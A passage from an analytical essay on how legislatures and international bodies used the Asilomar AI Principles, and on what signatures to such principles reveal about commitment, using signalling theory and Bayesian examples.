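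The analysis also suggests that resolutions are easy to lose track of. When the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote it, ACR 96 was still pending in that committee, yet they left it off their list of pending measures and used the 2018 signature count instead of the newer one in ACR 96. They also listed SCR 17 as pending in an Assembly committee almost eight months after Akin had reported its adoption.

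SB 1047 met resistance that the resolutions had not. Nine trade and business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it at the April hearing. The Senate passed it 32–1, as the Assembly privacy committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records. Seven fewer senators voted yes than had for ACR 215. In June the Assembly privacy committee approved the bill 8–0 with three members not voting, and *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) shows that one of the three was Hoover. He was present that day and voted on most of the other bills. In his resolution a year earlier, he had asked the Legislature to support "strict safety and control measures" for self-improving AI. That resolution would not have helped anyone predict his vote on SB 1047, although he could consistently support such measures and dislike this bill, and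 declining to vote is milder than voting no.

The Democrat Jacqui Irwin was the only person who voted in that committee on both ACR 215 and SB 1047, a later bill with comparable ideas. Irwin supported SB 1047. The 2018 endorsement remains on file under the Legislature's name, but most of the committee members who gave it had left the committee by the time of the SB 1047 vote.

FLI supported SB 1047 but wanted it tougher. In the passages the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, FLI asked for independent audits, because technology companies "should not be grading their own homework", and for the removal of a $500 million damage threshold from parts of the definition of dangerous capabilities. These are requests for enforcement, which the principles lack. In those passages, FLI did not cite the Legislature's endorsement of the principles, which it had once called an important and historic show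 of support.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The 2018 endorsement put no pressure on him, because he was not governor at the time and it had not required the governor's signature.

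Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. The March 2025 version provided for a public computing cluster and protected employees who reported critical risks at AI companies, but it omitted the safety duties of SB 1047. It passed its first Senate committee 13–0, and the next committee received no opposition in time for its hearing. Legislators can evidently agree on a binding bill, as they did on the resolutions, if it requires less of the companies. The votes and lobbying over SB 1047 had more to do with the burden of its duties than with any disagreement about whether AI should be safe.

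The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Judiciary Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) mentions neither the principles nor ACR 215, but it covers only an early version of the bill, and someone may have cited them later in the process. The same committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), published eleven weeks later, does mention the principles, in much the same words as the 2024 analysis. It analyzes AB 316, a bill that would stop defendants from arguing in court that an AI system had caused harm autonomously. The initials CK appear at the top of all three analyses, so one staff member probably wrote them and reused a paragraph of background where it seemed to fit.

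By then the paragraph no longer matched its source. Staff wrote that a "key admonition" of the principles was that people should "recognize that [AI's] risks are potentially catastrophic or existential". Those words appear in none of the 23 principles and come from the committee's own 2024 summary. They are also weaker than principle 21, which demands planning and mitigation. The analysis leaves out principle 9, on the responsibility of designers and builders, which was the obvious one to cite for a bill about who is responsible for harm.

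## How other governments and international bodies used the principles

Outside California, most public bodies that wrote about AI ethics either mentioned the Asilomar AI Principles in passing or left them out. Their widest influence on policy came indirectly, after a group of academics merged them with five other lists in 2018 and the result shaped the European Union's ethics guidelines. No government or parliament outside California is known to have endorsed the principles, and no known law makes any of the 23 a legal duty.

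A public body *mentions* the principles when it names them but would have written the same document without them. It uses them as a *source* when it adopts their wording or ideas, or uses them as input to a method that produces its own text. It *endorses* them when it formally declares its support, as the California legislature did in 2018. It turns a principle into a *binding rule* when someone must follow it or face a legal consequence.

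A legislature can copy an idea into law without naming its origin, so the principles may be a source for a law that never mentions "Asilomar". A similar idea doesn't prove that they were, because committees worried about the same technology often write similar sentences. Better evidence would be a citation, a drafting record, or a phrase so unusual that two authors are unlikely to have written it independently.

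### Advisers in Brussels and peers in London

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, mentioned the principles in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*, issued in Brussels on 9 March 2018. Before setting out its own proposals, the group described FLI's initiative and the 23 principles alongside work by IEEE and a draft declaration from Montreal. It noted that the principles' signatories were mostly scientists, AI researchers and people from industry.

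The group then wrote nine principles, on dignity, autonomy, responsibility, justice, democracy, the rule of law, safety, privacy and sustainability. Although it knew the Asilomar principles, it based its own on the EU treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Unlike the Asilomar text, the nine devote principles to democracy and the rule of law, and they don't cover superintelligence.

About five weeks later, a committee of the UK House of Lords published its own report, *AI in the UK* (2018). One chapter reviews the ethical initiatives then under way but leaves out the Asilomar principles, although DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had signed them and the committee had visited DeepMind in September 2017. The chapter covers three principles that the head of IBM had proposed in January 2017, the month of the Asilomar conference. It also covers DeepMind's new ethics unit, the industry-led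 Partnership on AI, IEEE's design manual, a British standard for robots, five principles from the accounting software company Sage, and a draft list from the innovation charity Nesta.

The committee could easily have missed the principles because, despite their thousands of individual supporters, no British institution was promoting them. According to its footnotes, it learned of several of these initiatives from organisations that had sent it written evidence, including Sage, DeepMind, IEEE and the British Standards Institution. The committee may also have known the principles and thought them irrelevant, since it believed that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines.

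Some of the committee's conclusions still resemble the Asilomar text. The committee wanted Britain to steer the world away from an AI "arms race" in which countries disregard safety and ethics, a position close to principle 5 on corner-cutting. But the House of Lords report credits that warning to researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whom members had met in Cambridge, rather than to FLI.

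The committee also proposed five principles for a national AI code. The first, according to Research Live's *UK needs AI code of ethics, says Lords report*, was that AI should be developed "for the common good and benefit of humanity". FLI's principle 23 is titled "Common Good" and also refers to the benefit of all humanity. The phrase is old, though, and the committee applied it to all AI, while principle 23 sets a condition on building superintelligence.

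The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a Recommendation on AI in May 2019 with the initial support of 42 countries. It became the best-known intergovernmental statement on AI at the time. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The Recommendation does not name the Asilomar principles, but short diplomatic texts tend to cite treaties and earlier intergovernmental agreements, so the omission does not show whether its drafters had read them.

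Critics outside government discussed the principles in much more detail than the European Group on Ethics, which only acknowledged that they existed. In their paper for the Federation of German Scientists, Bartosch and colleagues worked through the principles group by group, printed all 23 in an annex, and ended with their own recommendations for action. The federation is a private association, so its paper doesn't count as institutional uptake.

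### How the principles reached a committee in Vermont

On 28 April 2021, FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre gave the Vermont House Committee on Energy and Technology a copy of the Asilomar AI Principles, according to the General Assembly's list of documents for that day. He also submitted written testimony and comments on two AI bills, H.410 and H.263.

The committee warns on its page that posting a document "does not represent approval or endorsement". The principles therefore entered the legislative record as a witness's submission. This falls short of a mention in the sense used here, because the legislators had not yet written anything themselves.

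The contact continued into January 2022, when the Vermont House, and in particular Representative Lucy Rogers, asked FLI for specific comments on a new draft of H.410, a bill that would have created a state commission on AI. Brown and Gutierrez (2022) replied for FLI in *Comments on Draft 1.4*, suggesting four pieces of wording.

Two of them concerned a planned inventory of the state's automated decision systems. The draft already required officials to describe each system's intended benefits. FLI wanted them to also describe potential liabilities and "negative externalities" (harms to people outside the transaction). It also wanted them to disclose conflicts of interest. Brown and Gutierrez explained that even a system with sound data may make improper decisions because it serves a third party's goals, so the state should know whose goals the technology is aligned with.

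FLI's other two suggestions concerned the commission's yearly report. It asked for the report to cover short-term and long-term actions to make better use of AI or reduce its risks. It also asked for a summary of national bodies' recommendations, particularly those of the federal National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, and how they applied to Vermont.

The question about whose goals a system serves loosely resembles principle 10, under which highly autonomous systems should have goals aligned with human values. FLI had turned the principle into a question that an official could answer on a form. The memo otherwise has little in common with the principles, which Brown and Gutierrez did not mention. When legislators asked for help with a bill, FLI's staff offered clauses for an inventory and a report, which were more useful to them than a list of aims.

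The governor approved the bill on 24 May 2022 (Vermont General Assembly, *An act relating to the use and oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2022), and it took effect on 1 July as Act 132. According to the General Assembly's summary, the act set up a Division of Artificial Intelligence inside the state's digital services agency, with a director and an advisory council. The division must propose a code of ethics for the state's own use of AI and recommend policies and laws to the legislature. The agency must make the inventory of automated decision systems.

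None of those duties repeats an Asilomar principle, and the summary does not mention the principles. The act left the content of the code of ethics to the division, which could have drawn on the principles later.

One of FLI's other suggestions did get into the law. Brown and Gutierrez had proposed a summary of recommendations from "any relevant national bodies on artificial intelligence" and "their applicability to Vermont". The current statute, which the Vermont General Assembly last amended in 2026, requires the advisory council to consult "any relevant national bodies on artificial intelligence", including the same federal committee, "and its applicability to Vermont". The last phrase no longer makes sense, because in FLI's version it referred to recommendations, whereas the council must consult the bodies themselves. Somebody evidently moved the sentence from the yearly report to the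 council's duties without removing that phrase.

Two people might independently tell a state council to keep up with federal advice, but they would not both end the sentence with the same stray words. The matching words therefore show, as shared themes could not, that FLI's memo influenced a binding rule in Vermont. The rule imposes a small duty and stands until the section expires on 30 June 2030.

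Other people had a larger part in the act than FLI. Its lead sponsor, Brian Cina, said that the committee had taken testimony for a year, combined H.263 with H.410, and addressed many recommendations of a state AI task force that sat from 2018 to 2020. His statement is in *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*, a press release about the bill, which the House had passed unanimously, from VPIRG, a Vermont public interest group that supported it. Cina credited the task force, which has a better claim than FLI to credit for the act's structure.

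### How AI4People merged the principles into a European framework

The indirect route began with AI4People, a forum that the European research institute Atomium set up in early 2018 to advise on the social impact of AI. Its scientific committee, led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, published its conclusions that November as *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018). The committee saw that organisations were producing lists of principles faster than anyone could compare them, and it looked for the core ideas the lists shared.

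Floridi and colleagues chose six prominent lists, including those by the European Group on Ethics and the House of Lords committee. They left out principles about how to run research or an organisation. This removed the first five Asilomar principles, including principle 5 on avoiding a race, and five of the eight tenets of the Partnership on AI. They were left with 47 principles.

| List | Principles counted | Share of the 47 |
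|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | 18 | 38% |
| European Group on Ethics | 9 | 19% |
| Montreal Declaration (draft of 2017) | 7 | 15% |
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design* | 5 | 11% |
| House of Lords | 5 | 11% |
| Partnership on AI | 3 | 6% |

Floridi and colleagues then compared the 47 with four principles long used in medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They found that these four covered most of the material, and added a fifth, explicability, which means both being able to understand how a system works and knowing who is responsible for it. They also wrote 20 recommendations for European policy-makers.

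Asilomar contributed more principles than any other list, mainly because it was the longest. The committee did not weigh principles by number, and four of its five headings came from medicine, where they had been in use since the 1970s. Without the Asilomar list, the other 29 principles would very probably have fitted under the same five headings.

Floridi and colleagues also drew on the longer-term principles and acknowledged the Asilomar text as a source. Under non-maleficence, they used the phrase "capability caution", which is FLI's title for principle 19, and noted that the Asilomar text warned against recursive self-improvement. AI4People was not a public body, however, so its importance for institutional uptake depends on how much of its work the Commission's advisers kept.

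The European Commission had appointed 52 experts, including Floridi, to write guidelines for the EU. Their draft of December 2018 adopted the five AI4People headings and cited the project. The final version of April 2019 dropped beneficence and had four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The word "explicability" is rare enough to identify AI4People as the source. The experts also stated that they were building on the nine principles of the European Group on Ethics.

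Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI* reports that the experts said AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and added seven requirements for putting that into practice. These include human oversight, technical safety, privacy and transparency, which an organisation can check more easily than a general principle such as fairness.

In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, a binding law. One of its recitals recalls the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines as non-binding ethical principles. A series of documents therefore connects the Asilomar conference to the Act, but each had other sources for the same ideas. The Asilomar principles were an indirect source for the 2019 guidelines, and it would be wrong to call the AI Act an application of the Asilomar principles.

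### What surveys of AI guidelines can and can't show

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collected 84 documents on AI principles from governments, companies and other organisations and coded them by theme. Almost nine in ten had appeared after 2016. Five themes occurred in more than half of the documents, and none occurred in all 84.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) used a smaller, more selective sample of 36 prominent documents and sorted their contents into eight themes. Both samples included the Asilomar principles.

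| Theme | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Avoiding harm, or safety | 71% | 81% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |

The percentages differ partly because the teams defined their themes differently. Prominent documents also tend to be long, so they have room to touch on more themes.

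FLI's description of the principles as formative for later efforts seems to fit these numbers, since the Asilomar text has principles on safety, transparency, responsibility and privacy. But the text is weak on fairness and non-discrimination, the theme that Fjeld and colleagues found in every document they studied. None of the 23 principles forbids discrimination, and Fjeld and colleagues probably counted the text under this theme because principles 14 and 15 call for sharing the benefits of AI. Later authors who wrote about biased algorithms needed another source, and there were many news reports on the subject at the time.

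The order of publication weakens the case further. Roger Clarke, an Australian specialist in information technology and privacy, scored 22 sets of AI guidelines against 50 principles. His chronological list begins with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. FLI's Asilomar principles are sixth, after three documents from 2016 and one from the same month as the Asilomar conference. One of the 2016 documents came from the European Parliament, so European legislators were already working on the subject before the conference.

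FLI based its first draft of the principles on existing reports. A later list that also includes safety and privacy may therefore draw on the Asilomar principles or on those earlier reports, and counting shared themes can't show which.

### The test of principles 19, 22 and 23

A better test of influence is whether an official text repeats the ideas that most other lists lacked: principle 19's caution about assuming limits on future AI, principle 22 on systems that improve or copy themselves, and principle 23 on superintelligence. FLI did not invent these ideas. In 1965, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. An official text could therefore have taken them from another source, but repeating them would still be far stronger evidence of influence than including another paragraph on privacy.

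Apart from California's endorsement of the whole list, principle 19 came closest to official adoption in the European guidelines of 2019. Near the end, the guidelines say that certain long-term concerns deserve regular assessment because their impact could be high and their development is uncertain, which is roughly the attitude principle 19 recommends. A footnote names superintelligence as one possible concern and adds that many people consider such concerns unrealistic. The guidelines, which have no legal force, reduced AI4People's "capability caution" to this short passage and footnote.

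Principle 22 is the most interesting of the three because a similar concern later appeared in EU law. The recitals of the AI Act list models "making copies of themselves", self-replicating or training other models among the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models. The act requires providers of such models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks, so a company that ignored the danger of self-copying could have a legal problem in Europe.

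The wording can be traced to sources other than the Asilomar principles. The same phrase appears in a code of conduct that the G7 group of large economies published in October 2023, and a version of it appears in the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in July of that year. None of these texts cites the Asilomar principles. They share the term "self-replicate" with principle 22, but their phrasing matches each other's almost word for word. They are also less demanding than principle 22, since a duty to assess and reduce a risk leaves more room for judgement than "strict safety and control measures".

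FLI may have helped make the idea respectable among the people who wrote the later texts. Several of the companies at the White House employed signatories of the principles, and their staff could have brought the idea with them. Such personal influence leaves little trace in documents, and we can't use them to separate it from the effect of seven more years of progress in AI. Judging by its wording, the European provision comes from the diplomacy of 2023.

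No official text outside California is known to have adopted principle 23. Governments have often written that AI should benefit humanity, as the House of Lords committee did, but the principle is harder to accept than that because of the word "only", which would forbid a state or company to build superintelligence for its own advantage. A government that adopted it would be limiting itself as well as its companies.

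The House of Lords debated superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2026). Its 2018 committee had treated such machines as a distraction from more mundane risks, but in this debate a member warned of systems "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist" and of individuals using AI to make biological weapons that could kill millions.

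The words about the Nobel Prize winner came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had attended the Asilomar conference. To show that Amodei was not alone, the member cited a December 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. In 2017, a legislator who wanted to raise superintelligence could cite little except the opinions of prominent people, and a signed list was a convenient way to cite them. By 2026, the member could cite a company head's description of what he expected to build and a government institute's findings about the risks.

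## What a signature can show about commitment

A signature on the Asilomar AI Principles is evidence of commitment only if committed people were more likely to sign than uncommitted people. Commitment here means being willing to give something up to follow the principles, such as money, a lead over competitors or a research project. Agreement is weaker, because someone can sincerely agree with all 23 principles and still drop them as soon as they become inconvenient.

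### Costly signals and cheap talk

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence published a model of hiring that became the standard account of costly signals. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) explains the model. Employers can't observe how productive an applicant will be, but they can observe education. Spence assumed that education adds nothing to productivity and that productive people acquire it with less effort, money or time. If employers pay more to everyone above a certain level of education, productive applicants may find that level worth reaching while the others don't. Employers can then use education to identify productive applicants.

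For a signal to work, its cost has to differ enough between senders, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Suppose educated workers earn 40 more than uneducated ones, and a year of study costs a productive applicant 8 and an unproductive one 20. If employers require three years, productive applicants pay 24 to gain 40, while unproductive ones would have to pay 60, so only the productive applicants study. If employers require one year, everyone studies and the certificate is worthless as a signal. If a year cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them.

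Cheap talk is communication that requires no sacrifice and binds no one. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled how much of it a listener can believe. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. The sender gives only a rough range for what he knows, and the receiver can learn more when their interests are closer.

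Suppose an expert knows how serious a risk is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. An official wants to match the state's effort to the risk, but the expert always wants 10 points more effort than the official does. The expert can't credibly report an exact figure, because the official knows the expert would inflate it. But the expert can credibly say "low" for anything under 30 and "high" for anything over it. The official then sets the effort at the middle of the reported range, either 15 or 65. When the risk is exactly 30, the expert wants an effort of 40, which is equally far from both responses, so the expert gains nothing by lying when the risk is above or below 30. If the expert wanted 25 points more than the official, no message would be credible.

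According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, talk can reveal everything when sender and receiver want the same thing, but when their interests are directly opposed, they do no better than if the sender's message were meaningless. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in a paper also titled *Cheap Talk*, rejected both the common view that cheap talk is never credible and the opposite view that talking generally leads people to an efficient outcome.

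A signature on the principles can therefore be stronger evidence of commitment from one person than from another. A university researcher who wanted the public to know that AI safety mattered had little reason to mislead anyone. The head of an AI company has an interest in looking responsible whatever the company plans to do, and would sign with or without real commitment if signing had no drawbacks. The signatures that drew the most attention in 2017 are therefore among the hardest to interpret.

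### What signing cost

Signing was free. Nobody audited the signatories, set them a deadline or threatened them with a penalty. They only had to fill in a form, which took the same effort whether or not they were committed to the principles. Some probably benefited overall, since signing put their name on a list with Stephen Hawking's.

The risk of a later charge of hypocrisy is the one cost of signing that clearly fits Spence's model, because it falls mainly on people who mean to ignore the principles. The expected cost is the chance that critics can demonstrate a breach, multiplied by the damage to the signatory's reputation. That damage could be considerable for a famous laboratory head, but it was close to nothing for most of the 3,923 people in FLI's group of "others", because no journalist would look them up.

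Nobody was likely to prove that a signatory had breached the principles. A signatory whose company sold AI to an army could reply that this was not an arms race. One who built self-improving systems could call the company's safety measures "strict", a word the principles leave undefined. The Icelandic institute IIIM took a larger risk by promising to refuse military grants, because that promise could be checked.

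*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, deals with the middle ground between statements that carry no penalty if false and statements that others can verify. When lying carries some penalty, but not enough to prevent it, people tend to exaggerate, and those with the strongest claims can't fully separate themselves from others who make the same claims. Signing was an extreme case because the form had no gradations, so a researcher who had spent ten years on AI safety and a manager who wanted to look concerned each appeared as one name under the same text.

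In 2017 academics may also have faced some embarrassment over being associated with other signatories. Many AI researchers did not consider superintelligence a serious subject, and five of the 23 principles concerned AI far beyond the systems of the day. The evidence for this embarrassment is suggestive. Scott Alexander noticed that the conference programme placed superintelligence among more respectable subjects, which would have been a sensible precaution if the topic needed protection. In Conn's *Toby Walsh Interview* (2017), Walsh was pleased that people "both within and on the fringes of AI" were taking up the questions raised at the conference, so he evidently still thought the field had a fringe.

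Dan Weld is the best individual case, since he signed despite his public unease about principle 19. In the *Dan Weld Interview*, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), he said his highlights of the conference were the economists and lawyers he had met and a talk by Yann LeCun on neural networks. Signing was easier for a researcher who was uneasy about superintelligence because they could point to other parts of the text or state their reservation in an interview that FLI published.

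I think some academics did risk being teased for signing, but the risk was small for nearly all of them. It would have been highest for the earliest signatories. By February 2017, newspapers had printed the names of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, so a professor who signed then was in respectable company. An academic who accepted some teasing showed an interest in long-term risk, but not commitment to the principles as a whole. That interest has little bearing on whether the same person would observe principle 12, on personal data.

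### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a signature should change an observer's mind. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 AI researchers are committed, so an observer who knows nothing else about a researcher puts the probability of commitment at 30 per cent. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the committed researchers would sign.

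| Text | Committed signers | Other signers | Probability that a signer is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 60% of the rest sign | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| Demanding: 5% of the rest sign | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| Demanding, and only half the committed sign | 150 | 35 | 81% |

A signature raises the probability of commitment from 30 to only 39 per cent with the easy text, but to 89 per cent with the demanding one. Committed people sign at the same rate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often uncommitted people sign. The last row shows that a demanding text remains informative even if it puts off many of the people it was meant for.

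The odds that a researcher is committed are 3 to 7 before signing. A signature multiplies those odds by the rate at which committed researchers sign divided by the rate at which others sign. This ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, for the easy text and 90 divided by 5, or 18, for the demanding one. Only the ratio affects the result. If most researchers never saw the form, so that 9 per cent of the committed and 6 per cent of the rest signed the easy text, the chance that a signatory was committed would still be 39 per cent.

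The length of the list doesn't show how many signatories are committed either. If the assumptions held for the 1,797 researchers in FLI's latest count, about 700 of them would be committed if the text were easy to sign, and about 1,600 if it were demanding. On the same assumptions, the easy text collects more than twice as many names per 1,000 researchers (690 against 305), so an organisation that wants a long list has a reason to write a text that reveals little about its signatories' commitment.

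The Asilomar principles were much closer to the easy text, since the 90 per cent rule favoured wording that few would refuse. The rule also limits what an attendee's support for any one principle could show about their commitment. Suppose again that 30 per cent of attendees were committed, and that all of them supported a given principle. For support to reach 90 per cent, at least 60 of the other 70 in every 100 must have supported it too. Knowing that an attendee supported the principle would then raise the probability that they were committed from 30 per cent to about 33 per cent at most.

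Unlike the attendees, members of the public who signed online had to find and complete a form. Committed people may have been more willing to do that, which would make a signature somewhat better evidence of commitment than a vote. But they signed the text that had already passed the vote. FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre told Vermont legislators in 2021 that many of the principles are "almost self-evidently desirable". He meant this as a recommendation, and it was one for a legislature looking for common ground, but it also means that a person needs no special commitment to accept those principles.

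A few principles would have constrained some signatories more than others. Principle 23 would forbid a company to develop superintelligence for its own benefit, so an executive who planned to do that had a reason to hesitate before signing. But the form covered all 23 principles at once, so nobody can tell from a signature whether a given executive considered that one carefully or skimmed past it.

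### What the signatories said they meant

With its account of the drafting, FLI published comments from nine signatories, who focused on quite different parts of the text. Anca Dragan and Francesca Rossi discussed aligning AI with human values, Toby Walsh and Stefano Ermon discussed the arms race in autonomous weapons, and Yoshua Bengio discussed sharing prosperity. Guruduth Banavar of IBM called control over one's digital persona a fundamental right. Kay Firth-Butterfield expected profound change even before AI became "advanced".

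Weld and Roman Yampolskiy both picked principle 19, on not assuming limits to future AI, and read it in nearly opposite ways, a difference their signatures don't show. Yampolskiy wanted researchers to assume that AI would become maximally capable and prepare for that, as cryptographers prepare for the worst case. Weld was much more worried about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill than about a system deciding to kill by itself. He also worried about whether people who lose their jobs would have health care, education and a basic income.

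Several of the nine would have changed the wording. In the comments published by the Future of Life Institute, Rossi wanted principle 10 to extend beyond highly autonomous systems to those that work closely with people, including systems where a human makes the final decision. Walsh thought the immediate danger in the arms race came from "stupid AI" that can't tell combatants from civilians. These people had thought about the subject, and their remarks are good evidence of sincere agreement. But none of the nine mentioned anything they or their employers would do differently after signing. Ermon came closest when he said he didn't want his own work to help build weapons.

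Patrick Lin signed because the text brought earlier proposals together, which is a judgement on its drafting. He told the Future of Life Institute that the organisers "weren't just reinventing the wheel". In Conn's *How Smart Can AI Get?* (2017), Walsh described the principles as "just a start" and "a work in progress". In Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), the philosopher Susan Schneider called the culture of trust and transparency in principle 4 "a nice ideal" that some organisations, including governments, might not follow. She still thought it important to set the guidelines out.

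The Future of Life Institute (FLI) encouraged signatories to treat the principles as open to discussion. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* links to 15 interviews and 14 posts about the text and invites readers to disagree politely. Blue and Hogan, by contrast, describe the principles as a voluntary commitment by the people who signed. The difference matters for any later charge of hypocrisy, because breaking a promise is worse than joining a discussion and changing one's mind. The signatories' own words mostly suggest that they were joining a discussion.

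### A refusal

On 1 February 2017, two days after the principles were published, Bill Hibbard explained in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* why he would not sign them. He had written on AI safety, attended FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and signed a 2015 letter against an arms race in autonomous weapons, so he wasn't hostile to the cause or to open letters. He had not been invited to Asilomar.

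Hibbard objected that principles 7 and 8, though useful, were much too narrow. They call for explanations when an AI system causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision. Many actions of advanced AI would be too complex and subtle for people to notice, so there might be no visible harm to prompt an explanation. He wanted developers to make public the purpose and means of every advanced system. Otherwise people would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities fairly. He gave the example of an AI companion that talks to a child every day while its owner sells the chance to influence the child's opinions. Principle 12 would give people control over the data they generate, but they couldn't use that control sensibly without knowing what the system was for.

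He answered two objections. The first was that openness would help criminals build dangerous AI. He replied that the real barrier was data rather than algorithms, and that governments could detect large systems by their use of processors, electricity and network capacity. His point about data is weaker now, because people who never had the data can copy and run a published model. The second objection was that companies would lose their competitive advantage, and he replied that the stakes mattered more.

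The clause Hibbard wanted would have made the signatures far more informative. A company head who endorsed full disclosure of purpose and means would have been endorsing a real commercial loss, and outsiders could have seen whether the disclosure followed. It would probably also have failed the 90 per cent test. (Some committed people would have opposed it too, for fear of misuse.)

Hibbard refused to sign because he wanted stronger principles, which also complicates the estimate in the easy case above. There, a researcher who doesn't sign has only about a 10 per cent probability of being committed, because nine in ten committed researchers sign. Blue and Hogan list other non-signatories, among them Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Joy Buolamwini and Meredith Whittaker, all well known for criticising the harms of existing AI. Whatever their reasons, an observer who read a missing signature as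 indifference would misjudge some of the field's most active critics.

### What interviews with later signatories add

Nobody appears to have interviewed a broad sample of the people who signed the principles, but two MIT students did something similar for another FLI text, the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, mainly to ask why they had signed. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26 per cent. They spoke to 21 people, and the rest filled in one of two questionnaires.

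Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the text. Benjamin Rosman, a professor in South Africa, said he had weighed up the letter and found that on average its sentiment matched his own.

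The signatories in the study had signed the letter to get attention from developers, regulators or the public. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought that it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to get involved, and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. James Koppel, who feared for humanity's survival, would have done a lot to make one more person take the risk seriously. Joe Kwon would have been happy with public attention even if the pause never came. Every signatory in the study thought that AI was developing too fast and that the free market couldn't be left to control it.

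Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was small and included only signatories who chose to reply. Respondents also read and approved how the paper represented them, which protects against misquotation but may have led some to present their motives more favorably. They answered in April and May 2023, after weeks of public argument about the letter, when it would have been natural to play down a demand that had plainly failed.

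The finding that applies best to the principles is that people sign texts they only partly agree with. The pause letter made a single controversial demand with a time limit, and some experts signed it even though they rejected that demand. People were probably no more selective about signing the Asilomar principles, which are 23 mild aims with no demand attached. So a signature can't establish that the person supported principle 22 or any other single principle.

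The motives for signing the 2023 letter apply less well to the Asilomar Principles. People signed the letter to raise an alarm about products already on sale, knowing it would annoy powerful companies, whereas in 2017 those companies' own research leaders were signing. Each principle had also passed a vote, while the letter's text had not, so full agreement with the text was probably more common among the Asilomar signatories, even if willingness to make sacrifices for it was not.

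### The charge of ethics washing

Critics argue that companies use AI ethics statements to improve their reputations and put off regulation, a practice known as ethics washing. Blue and Hogan, who cite Ben Wagner's 2018 work among their sources, apply this argument to the Asilomar principles, which they see as a way to strengthen industry control over the rules for AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the same accusation about the 2019 European guidelines, which he helped write. He objected that the expert group had weakened the list of forbidden uses of AI that he had helped draft. But the legal scholar Elettra Bietti has warned against dismissing moral argument itself because companies abuse its vocabulary.

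The critics have a good argument about incentives. Blue and Hogan quote a warning from Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, that it would be too late for scientists to find common cause with the public once corporate researchers dominated a field. This fits Sobel and Crawford's result that talk becomes less informative as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. Like the publicly funded biologists of 1975, many of the people at Asilomar in 2017 had careers at stake, but their shares and employers were at stake too.

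But there is little evidence for the critics' factual claim that companies used these particular principles to avoid regulation. No company is known to have signed as a company. In California, the 2018 resolution's author did argue that it would help the state's "competitive edge", which is the kind of reputational benefit the critics have in mind. But when the state considered a bill that would impose legal duties in 2024, the industry group whose objections appear in the Senate committee's analysis called the dangers imaginary. That would have been an obvious time to argue that the industry already had principles and needed no law. FLI, which wrote the principles, wanted the bill to be stricter.

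A successful case of ethics washing might leave no such record, because a legislator who felt reassured by a list of famous names and never drafted a bill wouldn't appear in any committee analysis. The long gap between California's endorsement in 2018 and its first frontier AI bill fits that explanation, but it equally fits the simpler one that legislators saw no urgent problem until chatbots appeared. The evidence supports a narrower criticism than Blue and Hogan's, which is that signing brought some people credit they had done little to earn, whether or not anyone planned it.

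### What cheap endorsements can still do

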